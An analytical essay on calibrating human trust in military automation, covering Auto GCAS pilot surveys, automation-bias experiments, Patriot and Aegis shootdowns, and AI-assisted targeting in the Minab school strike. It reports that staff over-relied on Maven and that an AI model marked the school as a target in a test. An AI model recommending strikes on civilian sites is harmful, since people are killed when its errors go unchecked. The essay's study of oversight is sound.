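The Air Force began fielding Auto GCAS on its F-16s in 2014. Joseph Lyons, a research psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, says in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots "did not really like" a system that took full control of their aircraft. He and his colleagues followed pilots' opinions from 2015 to 2018, sampling about 500 F-16 pilots. The table's figures come from Lyons's *Trust Research in AFRL* (2021). The activation rate is presumably the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over.

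| Year of study | Survey responses | Interviews | Pilots' trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, "moderate at best" | About 10% |
| Second | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| Third | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain about it. Rules varied between units, and some flew with it off. This was disuse, because the system could already save lives. Explaining what had caused each error helped build trust, as did news of an early save.

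On 5 May 2016 a foreign trainee passed out during a training flight, and Auto GCAS rolled his F-16 upright and recovered it, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Lyons says the tipping point of the second year was a save of a student that pilots could watch on video. By then instructors were also telling pilots to practice triggering a recovery themselves, so more of them knew what the maneuver felt like. Pilots complained about a new kind of nuisance activation, and by the third year engineers had a fix on the way.

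The saves, the training and the fixes came during the same years, so the study can't show how much each contributed to the rise in trust. The number of survey responses fell by nearly half, so some of the rise could reflect who kept answering. The study does show that trust in a good system can take years to develop, even when the system protects the user's own life.

Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might fly more aggressively if they believed Auto GCAS would always save them. To find out whether that has happened, researchers would have to compare how low and how aggressively pilots fly with and without the system, because surveys of trust can't show it.

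A crash in Taiwan shows why pilots also need to know when Auto GCAS won't work. On 6 January 2026 an F-16 disappeared during a night mission after its pilot reported a fault in the mission computer (FlightGlobal, *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*). The aircraft didn't have Auto GCAS, and the air force urged the United States to install it faster. But a former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) pointed out that the system relies on data from the mission computer and couldn't have worked if that computer had failed. A well-informed pilot would trust Auto GCAS to help if the pilot lost consciousness, but not if the mission computer failed. A survey that measures only overall trust in the system would miss this difference.

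#### Saves and extensions

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in 12 incidents. AFRL's page gives an earlier count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. AFRL also claims the system can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 crashes into the ground, though Lyons and colleagues describe a similar figure as a design goal based on past accidents. The saves are strong evidence that the system works when it activates, but they don't show how often it interrupts pilots needlessly or how many fly with it off.

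The Air Force moved Auto GCAS to the F-35 in 2019, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that it will eventually protect more than 3,200 of those jets. The US Navy is about to install it on its F/A-18E/F fighters and EA-18 jamming aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin will also supply it for Israel's F-16s.

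Extending the system to other aircraft has taken new engineering. Taiwan's older F-16s have analog flight controls, so each needs new wiring and a special flight-control computer before Auto GCAS can fly it. Engineers have also developed a version that prevents collisions between aircraft, which is harder because the other aircraft moves, and combined it with the original.

### What may not carry over to weapons

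A pilot knows at once when Auto GCAS activates by mistake, but a gunner may never learn whether an object shot down two miles away was hostile. Without that feedback, the gunner has little basis for adjusting their trust to match the software's performance.

The consequences also differ. A needless pull-up spoils a maneuver, but a correct one usually saves the life of the pilot whose aircraft the system takes over. A mistaken shot from a gun can kill someone who never agreed to the risk, and the gunner may feel less pressure than a pilot to doubt the software.

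The physics is also simpler. The ground doesn't disguise itself or change its tactics, so engineers could reduce the nuisance problem to a number of seconds. They have no comparable equation for how long a gun should wait before classifying an approaching drone as not friendly.

Save videos raised pilots' trust in a system that deserved it. The same effect is more worrying for weapons, because a video of a spectacular hit could spread just as quickly among gunners and raise their trust in software that often picks the wrong target.

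Some of the method should still transfer. The base could measure how many false alarms gunners tolerate before they start ignoring them, show gunners what the software is about to select, and explain each error afterward. The gun submitted 880 targets in a month, while most F-16 pilots had still never experienced an activation by the third year of the study. If someone establishes what those targets really were, the gunner can learn the software's weaknesses much faster than the pilots could learn theirs.

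### Reliance on advice about targets

Unlike Auto GCAS, software that advises on targets requires its operator to judge whether it is right. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied that kind of decision in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

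After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their answers. The experimenters said it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. When an AI gave the advice, people with the lowest scores had an estimated 20 percent chance of switching their answer. The chance peaked at 25 percent as scores rose, then fell to 16 percent at the highest scores. They conclude that complete beginners tend to distrust AI, people with a little background tend to trust it too much, and people with the most background are better balanced. Switching after AI advice also fell with skill at the task, from more than 25 percent among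 people who got every practice round wrong to 18 percent among those who got every round right.

If the same pattern holds for gunners, a short introductory course could make them more likely to trust AI too readily than no course at all. But the experimenters measured participants' backgrounds rather than assigning them, so some other difference between participants may explain the curve. The curve's upper end also rests on few people, since the average background score was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 and only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

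Switching isn't always a mistake, because someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Participants who did badly in practice provide a better sign of calibration. Those with more background in AI made more accurate decisions about AI advice, with accuracy rising from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

#### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. The cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the comparison group in 45.1 percent. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may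 reduce misuse without reducing disuse.

These percentages may understate how often people follow wrong advice, because they seem to count every trial with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. When Kahn and colleagues analyzed only the trials with wrong advice, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. Both rates are higher than the earlier ones, but the gap between the groups remains.

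The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to accept. If the advice was correct in about half the trials, a rejection figure of 44.4 percent of all trials would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine-tenths of the correct advice. More likely, the count includes cadets who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the adviser.

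The cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it wasn't, while the public switched about equally often in both cases. The cadets' response is encouraging for phased fielding, which depends on operators taking test results seriously. But the "tested" advisers in this experiment were no more accurate than the others, and since the advice was wrong about half the time, the cadets' general reluctance to follow it was sensible. The experiment can't show whether they would rely enough on software that is right nine times in ten.

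#### Pilots in air combat

Pilots can't fill in a questionnaire during a dogfight, so researchers in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program also studied their behavior. At the University of Iowa, they flew pilots in an instrumented training jet and recorded where the pilots looked. A pilot who keeps checking on the software has less attention for the rest of the battle. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026), also from Iowa, describes research on ways to calibrate that attention while keeping the pilot's workload low.

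Eye movements show how much a pilot relies on the software from moment to moment. A pilot should check it more often when it is near its limits, so testers need to compare glances in easy and difficult conditions rather than assume that fewer are better. The X-62A's safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during its dogfights, but it is even harder to infer trust from that, because they may have watched it nervously throughout.

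PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes the *pull-down effect*, in which one unreliable drone makes a person supervising several drones trust the whole group less. This loss of trust is reasonable if the cause is a software error and all the drones run the same software, but not if the cause is a cracked camera on one drone.

### Why acceptance is a poor measure

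Plummer (2025), in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, proposes requiring military AI to pass an "operator trust gate" before production or deployment. Plummer, a former Army officer and defense official, wants the people who use a system to define what makes it trustworthy, and says adoption would then become the measure. He has a point, since soldiers won't benefit from equipment they don't use. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, likewise expects trust to determine how widely the military uses AI, though he wants to keep and modernize independent testing.

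Operators can accept nearly all of a system's advice, which looks like success, without making better decisions. Suppose the software labels 90 objects out of 100 correctly, and its operators accept 88 of the 90 right labels and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. They have accepted 96 percent of its advice and decided correctly 90 times, 88 by accepting right labels and twice by rejecting wrong ones. They would have been right just as often if they had accepted every label without looking.

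Acceptance can also stay the same while performance changes a lot. In the table, crew B is the one just described.

| Crew | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Acceptance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 96% | 94 |
| B | 88 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 96% | 90 |
| C | 86 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 96% | 86 |
| D | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 90% | 96 |

A gate based on acceptance would give crews A, B and C the same score and rank crew D last, even though crew D makes the best decisions.

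A little algebra shows when operators improve on the software. Let a be the share of labels that are right, h the share of right labels that operators accept, and f the share of wrong labels that they accept. The share of correct decisions is

a h + (1 − a)(1 − f)

Accepting everything gives a. Operators therefore do better than that only if

(1 − f) / (1 − h) > a / (1 − a)

The left side is the rate at which operators reject wrong labels divided by the rate at which they reject right ones. If the software is right 90 percent of the time, this ratio must be more than nine for their overrides to improve accuracy. Crew B rejects 20 percent of wrong labels and about 2.2 percent of right ones, a ratio of nine, so its operators add nothing even though they can tell good advice from bad fairly well. If the software improves to 99 percent, the ratio must be more than 99, so better software makes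 it harder for people to improve on it by overruling it.

This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If crew B's two catches were friendly helicopters that the software had labeled hostile, and its two mistaken rejections let small drones through, the commander would probably be glad to have the crew. She needs to count each kind of error separately and decide in advance how much each matters.

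Plummer also suggests asking whether a system works with poor communications, whether it reduces mental workload and whether it fails gracefully. Those questions would be a much better basis for deciding whether to move a system to the next stage than whether operators have adopted it.

### What a gate should measure

The commander needs to know how well the gunner and the software each do alone, and how well they do together on comparable targets. Shadow operation provides the first two measurements. Suppose the software gets 90 out of 100 right and the pair also gets 90. If the gunner alone gets 92, the advice has made the gunner worse, and the software should stay in shadow operation. If the gunner alone gets 85, the advice has helped, but the gunner adds nothing to the software's overall accuracy. The commander would then want to know whether the gunner catches the most dangerous errors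 before deciding how much authority to give the software.

She should also see the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice separately. To measure reliance properly, testers need the gunner's own answer before the advice appears, as in the aircraft experiments. Otherwise they can't distinguish a gunner who followed the software from one who had already reached the same conclusion. Recording a first answer every time would slow gunners down and could make them stick to that answer, so testers might do it only in some drills.

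Testers should report results separately for each important condition. Suppose the software is much less accurate at dusk than by day, but a gunner accepts 90 percent of its labels at both times. That gunner's trust has poor resolution, even if the overall figures look good.

Good software rarely gives wrong advice, so testers will have trouble collecting enough cases to measure how often operators accept it. If operators accept 8 of 10 wrong labels, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true acceptance rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent. If they accept 80 of 100, it narrows to about 71 to 87 percent. The gun made only ten wrong selections in its last month of firing on consent, so collecting 100 would take about ten months at that rate.

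Testers can plant errors to speed this up, but planting too many would change what they are measuring. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people follow more wrong advice from automation that is consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varies. A gunner who sees an error every few minutes will be more alert than one who sees ten a month. A drill full of planted errors therefore gives an optimistic estimate, and testers should check it against longer drills in which errors are as rare as in normal use.

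Testers should also measure how quickly a gunner's reliance on the software adjusts when its accuracy changes. In a drill, they could make the software less accurate without telling the gunner, and count how many wrong labels the gunner accepts before becoming more careful. They could then restore its accuracy and see whether the gunner starts using it again. Gunners need to make both adjustments, because retraining the software can change where it is reliable.

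Surveys and interviews still help explain why people behave as they do. Researchers could have learned from a log that some F-16 units flew with Auto GCAS off, but they had to talk with pilots to learn that early errors and lack of information caused much of their distrust. The researchers passed what they learned to the engineers, who used it to improve the system. If gunners start hiding the boxes on their screens, the commander should ask them why before she orders them to leave the boxes on.

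## Whether human supervision makes the middle stages safe

Phased fielding assumes that a weapon is safer with someone supervising it than without. For the air-base gun, it assumes that the gunner will stop most of the wrong shots the gun would take on its own. If the gunner can't recognize wrong shots in time to stop them, the gun is effectively unsupervised.

### What a veto needs

To veto a wrong shot, the gunner needs time, independent information, attention, authority and practice.

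The enemy partly controls how much time the gunner has. Suppose the camera can identify a small drone 1,200 meters away, and the gun has to fire before the drone comes within 600 meters. A drone flying at 40 meters per second covers the 600 meters in between in 15 seconds. If the software takes three seconds to classify the drone and aim, the gunner has 12 seconds left, or three if the drone flies at 100 meters per second.

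*Independent information* comes from a source the software didn't use, such as a flight schedule, a phone line to the control tower or binoculars. Without it, the gunner can only recheck the picture that led to the software's error. Suppose the gunner misses 10 percent of the errors visible on the screen, but half of all errors come from a radar fault that makes the screen wrong too. The gunner misses all of those, and so misses 55 percent of errors overall. Drills that plant only visible errors would still show a 10 percent miss rate.

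People struggle to stay attentive when the software is nearly always right. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked on the Patriot air-defense system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that people are very poor at watching an automated system for long periods and stepping in at the right moment. He quotes a general who described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

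A gunner with *authority* can veto a shot without asking anyone, and won't be punished for it if the target turns out to be hostile. If the commander reprimands gunners for every drone they let through but never for a wrong shot, they will soon stop using the veto.

Practice has to include difficult cases. Hawley found that crews who had rehearsed only fixed procedures handled unusual situations badly, as did the software they were supervising.

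Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in the field. That is mostly true of the time and information available, which depend on sensors and displays. The commander can still improve the other conditions by shortening shifts, protecting gunners who veto in good faith and making drills harder.

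### Patriot in 2003

Patriot fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it waits for an operator to authorize each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. These modes match the gun's stages of firing on consent and firing unless vetoed. A crew can switch between them in a moment.

According to Hawley, engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defense against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when almost any risk of error would have been acceptable. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. Early studies found that its software handled ambiguous cases unreliably, so when the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

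That limit ended in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode because Iraqi ballistic missiles left operators too little time to work through each engagement. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. After the war, the Army was confident in the automatic mode and reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, but it had little effect.

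In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. In the other two of its 11 engagements, Patriot shot down friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

#### The Tornado

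Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the rules allowed a battery to fire at such missiles in self-defense.

Accounts differ on the crew's role in the Tornado shootdown. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says that automation, and the speed at which it acted, was probably enough on its own to cause it. But *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Hawley says the batteries were in automatic mode when they shot down the F/A-18, so CSET is presumably describing the Tornado. If so, requiring consent for every shot would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew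 gave consent.

#### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

Then electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that didn't exist. To prepare for an engagement, the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker searched for the nonexistent target and found the F/A-18.

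The commanders had added a human decision, but the officer who made it didn't know, or had forgotten in the rush, that it would fire a missile. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair and calls it hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18, and without that knowledge the ability to abort was of little use.

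#### What the investigators found

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The radio system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot batteries received little information from other radars and aircraft, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software.

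That method would have suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile that Patriot engaged. With about 60 batteries scanning the sky, the board estimated that the possible observations of friendly aircraft numbered in the millions. If there were two million, the two shootdowns would be an error rate of one in a million. Testers would have needed about three million observations without an error to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate was that low.

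The crews experienced errors at a much higher rate, because they had to judge only the few tracks that the software classed as threats. Two of the 11 tracks that Patriot engaged were friendly. Operators would check every track if they knew this, but would see little reason to if they knew only the rate of one in a million.

*Machine Failing* (2024) attributes such accidents more to how the military acquires and develops software. It describes another Patriot accident, in which the computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists had already written a patch but didn't prioritize it, because they doubted crews would go that long without restarting the computer. Hawley, by contrast, calls the 2003 shootdowns "normal accidents", meaning that such a complex system was bound to fail in some unexpected way. Both explanations are reasons not to rely on the veto, since crews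 can't correct a tracking error they can't see.

#### What changed afterward

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defense, without permission from an Air Force controller. That protected friendly aircraft, but it also made Patriot largely useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive before anyone can get permission. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

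The Army also accepted that the software could be wrong. It added oversight of engagement decisions, included cases like those of 2003 in training, and taught operators to question how the system had classified a track. The Defense Science Board had also wanted changes to the software and displays that would give operators more control.

Hawley thought these changes were not enough. Training was not much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 kept happening in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

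He doesn't conclude that people should approve every shot. In a large missile attack, operators who restrict the automation too much could be overwhelmed. A supervised stage can therefore be riskier than an autonomous one if the main danger is failing to stop the enemy's attack.

### The Navy's Aegis

The Navy's Aegis, a shipboard air-defense system, can do much the same things as Patriot, including firing without human input while a person watches. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the two to show how an organization's rules and training affect what operators do with similar technology.

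| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| How crews turn on automation | They choose a mode; Hawley calls automatic engagement mostly all or nothing | They activate separate rules, singly or together, such as one for identifying aircraft within a set area |
| Official preference | In 2002, automatic engagement by default | Decisions by the crew |
| Identifying an aircraft | The 2003 crews trusted the software's classification | Several qualified sailors take part, and can do it by hand even in an autonomous mode |
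| Training | Before 2003, mostly rote drills | A 1991 manual warns that identification equipment may be faulty |
| Serious accident | The Tornado and F/A-18, 2003 | An Iranian airliner, 1988 |

The Navy's arrangement puts the crew in a better position to use a veto, because more people look at each aircraft and the crew can automate one task without automating the rest. But the USS Vincennes was an Aegis ship, and its crew rejected a correct identification of an airliner. They reported that the aircraft was descending when Aegis showed it climbing, and they shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

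The Vincennes crew did more than supervise, because it could also start an engagement. A crew with that power can add wrong shots of its own, even when the software is right. A gunner who can only veto shots may block a correct one and let a hostile drone through, but can't cause a wrong shot.

Doubting the equipment doesn't necessarily make a crew hold fire, either. Under the 1991 manual, sailors are to send friendly aircraft to investigate a contact that doesn't identify itself. If there is no time, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". An Aegis crew that distrusted its software could therefore still fire at a friendly aircraft whose radio had failed, as could a Patriot crew that trusted its own.

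The comparison shows that "a human approves each shot" is an incomplete description of a stage. The commander also needs to specify what that person sees, how long they have to decide and how they have trained. The comparison can't establish which service's approach is safer, because three shootdowns are too few to estimate a rate and the 2003 batteries had far more friendly traffic overhead than most ships ever will.

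### How supervision hides failures

A good supervisor makes the software look better than it is. Suppose the gun's software picks a wrong target in 2 percent of cases, and the gunner fails to catch 10 percent of those errors. The gun then fires at a wrong target in 0.2 percent of cases. If the commander removes the gunner, the rate rises tenfold, to 2 percent, even though the software has not changed.

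The risk can also rise while the gunner is still there, without a change of stage or a gate review. After months of good advice, the gunner may come to trust the software and miss half of its errors, which would raise wrong shots fivefold, to 1 percent.

| Per 10,000 targets | Software errors | Caught | Wrong shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunner misses 10% of errors | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Gunner misses 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
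| Gunner misses 50%, and better software makes half as many errors | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| No gunner | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Better software may not make up for a less careful gunner. Even after the developers halve the number of errors, the trusting gunner lets through two and a half times as many wrong shots as the alert gunner did with the old software. To bring wrong shots back down to 20, the developers would have to cut errors to 40 per 10,000 targets, a fifth of the original number.

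A commander who looks only at wrong shots will take a long time to notice any of this. With the alert gunner, there is an 82 percent chance of no wrong shots in the first 100 targets, but only a 13 percent chance that the software will make no errors on them. The commander would therefore probably see no wrong shots even though the software had already made errors.

At the next gate, she should therefore count every error the gunner caught as though the gun had fired. Analysts first have to check each veto, because some will be the gunner's mistakes. They also have to check a sample of the shots the gunner allowed, because the number of vetoes alone can be misleading. When the gunner becomes less careful, caught errors fall from 180 to 100, and the software appears to have improved by almost half. If drills show that the gunner now catches only 50 percent of errors, the true total is 100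 divided by 0.5, or 200.

The Army had warnings of this kind about Patriot. Besides the reported near misses of 1991, operational tests before 2003 produced some of the same kinds of incident, and Hawley says the Army didn't act on them. Putting the launchers on standby could have hidden more warnings, because a false track couldn't then cause a shot. A day without a mistaken shot was therefore little evidence of what the automatic mode would have done with the launchers ready.

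### Software that recommends targets

Starting with advice looks safe for the air-base gun, but is much less safe when software advises a headquarters on which buildings to hit with missiles.

The American military does this with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data and lets staff plan a strike in one program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (March 2026) reports that Maven also draws on language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons when the United States attacked Iran on 28 February.

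*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times and based largely on unnamed officials, reports that preparing lists of proposed targets used to take staff hours, but that Maven did much of that work in several minutes before the attack on Iran. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

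Having more targets and less time for each one makes a new stage, even though people still approved the strikes and their role would usually be described as unchanged. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, argue that as software does more of the ranking and filtering, the person goes from deciding to supervising while keeping the formal authority to decide. They add that commanders may judge the results of a strike through the same data systems that recommended it. A wrong entry could then remain uncorrected after the strike, because the system would record the target as destroyed without rechecking what it was.

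#### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says that automation doesn't replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but doesn't supply them.

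According to the same document, AI will shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it, and the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A supervisor with less time seems unlikely to rely less on the software, unless someone measures that reliance and slows the process when it gets too high.

The doctrine does suggest one useful check, in which AI compares data from several sources to see whether they agree. Some targeting experts want software to also compare proposed targets with public sites such as Google Maps and refer anything odd to a person. That would give supervisors the independent information they need to veto a target. When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". That may well be true, but it doesn't address whether people examine the software's recommendations.

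### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so most of what is known about AI's role comes from anonymous officials.

The error began long before Maven made any recommendation. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the military's main intelligence database still listed it as a Guard facility. Satellite images show walls separating it from the base by 2017, and a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018. Air Force Times reports that the school also had a website and was active on social media. An American analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database.

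Staff entered the site into Maven with its old label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The people checking it may have had no better information than the software. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that didn't show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 images, unless the officials' images were older than reported or nobody recognized what they showed. Semafor also says that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target.

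No one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90 percent, and the team at Central Command, which carried out the strike, went from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether such a review would have raised questions. Even the ten-person team couldn't have examined everything. At an hour per target, ten people working 12-hour days would need more than eight days to check 1,000 targets, and one person would need about 83 days.

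#### What investigators have said about AI

In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. That month, Semafor's sources blamed people instead of AI. In September, officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Those staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials couldn't explain why. Palantir replied that finding flaws in intelligence was not its responsibility and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

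These accounts are compatible. An outdated database could have supplied the error, and staff could have failed to catch it because they thought the software was checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita call this kind of failure an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert. Such an error could happen even if Maven worked as its makers intended.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) gives a different account. It relays a CNN report from July, in which three sources said that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence because of "expediency". The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform. If both accounts are right, some staff were waiting for an alert while others were dismissing alerts they already had. The remedy depends on which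 problem mattered more. Better alerts would help staff who are waiting for them, but staff who ignore alerts need more time, or an order not to proceed until someone has resolved the alerts.

According to officials involved in the investigation, over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence, a compressed schedule and cuts to civilian protection. Nobody has shown publicly that AI first identified the school as a target, or that a person with the same data and more time would have rejected it.

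A person familiar with the work says that Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it has already caught some. A later experiment suggests caution about such checks. The evaluation company Vals gave AI models satellite images from 2024 and 2025, which showed the wall between the school and the base, and asked them to mark military targets. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials, more than any other model. The experiment shows that up-to-date images aren't enough to prevent this mistake if the software is set up to find targets or the person using it expects to find one. It doesn't show that any of the models had a part in the strike, and asking a model to find targets is different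 from asking it to look for reasons to reject one.

The Pentagon has expanded its use of Maven without waiting for the investigation. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports that Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg moved to make it an official program and ordered every service to adopt it by September 2026. Officials briefed on the decision reportedly argued that targeting in Iran, even counting Minab, was better than it would have been without Maven. To support that claim, the Pentagon would need to know how many other targets had outdated labels, including those where a mistaken strike killed nobody and attracted no attention. In October, senior officials intended to withhold the Minab report until after the elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

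## Which failures early stages reveal and which they miss

An outdated target label does no visible harm until someone fires at the place it describes. Many faults in military software are like this, so testers who wait for accidents will find them late. They can expose such faults sooner in several ways, but each method misses some.

### How testers find faults

Suppose that in a month of shadow operation the gunner detects 90 drones and the software detects 80, including 75 that the gunner also detected. Analysts can study the 15 drones that only the gunner detected and the five that only the software detected. They can also estimate how many both missed. The software detected five-sixths of the drones the gunner did, so if it detects the same share of all drones, there were about 96 in total. The gunner and the software detected 95 between them, so both missed about one.

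That estimate assumes that the gunner and the software miss drones for unrelated reasons. If another 20 drones flew in low against dark trees, where neither could see them, the log would look the same. To find out whether drones were getting through that way, the crew would need to use another kind of sensor or fly their own drones along that route.

Exercises put a system among the people and units it will work with, so they can expose flaws in the plan for using it as well as in the system itself. *Prototype Warfare* (Richards, 2026) describes a 1929 naval exercise in which the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga left the battle fleet and launched a dawn strike on the Panama Canal. The strike showed how far a carrier could reach. But the Saratoga was also "sunk" three times, which showed how vulnerable a carrier was without proper escorts, something that tests of its engines and flight deck would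 not have revealed.

An exercise can't reveal failures that arise only under conditions its organizers leave out. Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026) describes a 2022 exercise in which uncrewed vessels in the Middle East identified training targets and reported them to command centers ashore. This tested the sensors and radio links, but training targets have little reason to hide, so it may not have shown how well the vessels would find an enemy that does.

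Engineers can also cause faults on purpose. Hobbs and colleagues suggest giving their satellite controller a faulty sensor or actuator during ground tests, though they haven't yet done so. This lets engineers see how a system copes with a failed part without waiting for one to fail, but it tests only the faults they think of.

A team playing the enemy looks for the most damaging inputs, which random testing may never produce. But the team knows only what its own side knows, and safety rules may forbid it from jamming radios near a town. A real enemy can also recover a wrecked drone and study it for months.

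Limited operational use exposes a system to events nobody planned. Richards describes four uncrewed prototype vessels that spent five months in the Pacific, visiting Japan and Australia alongside a carrier strike group. Together they covered 46,651 nautical miles, mostly under autonomous control. That much time at sea should reveal problems with wear, maintenance and working beside crewed ships. It reveals much less about how a system performs in conditions that commanders avoid because they don't yet trust it.

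Near misses can have the same causes as accidents, so reports of them can reveal those causes before an accident happens. The commander should define a near miss in advance, for example as any wrong shot that the gunner vetoed with less than a second left. If reports fall from 20 a month to five, the gun may have become safer, or the gunners may have tired of filing reports. An automatic log of late vetoes would show which. Neither the reports nor the log would include a mistake that nobody noticed.

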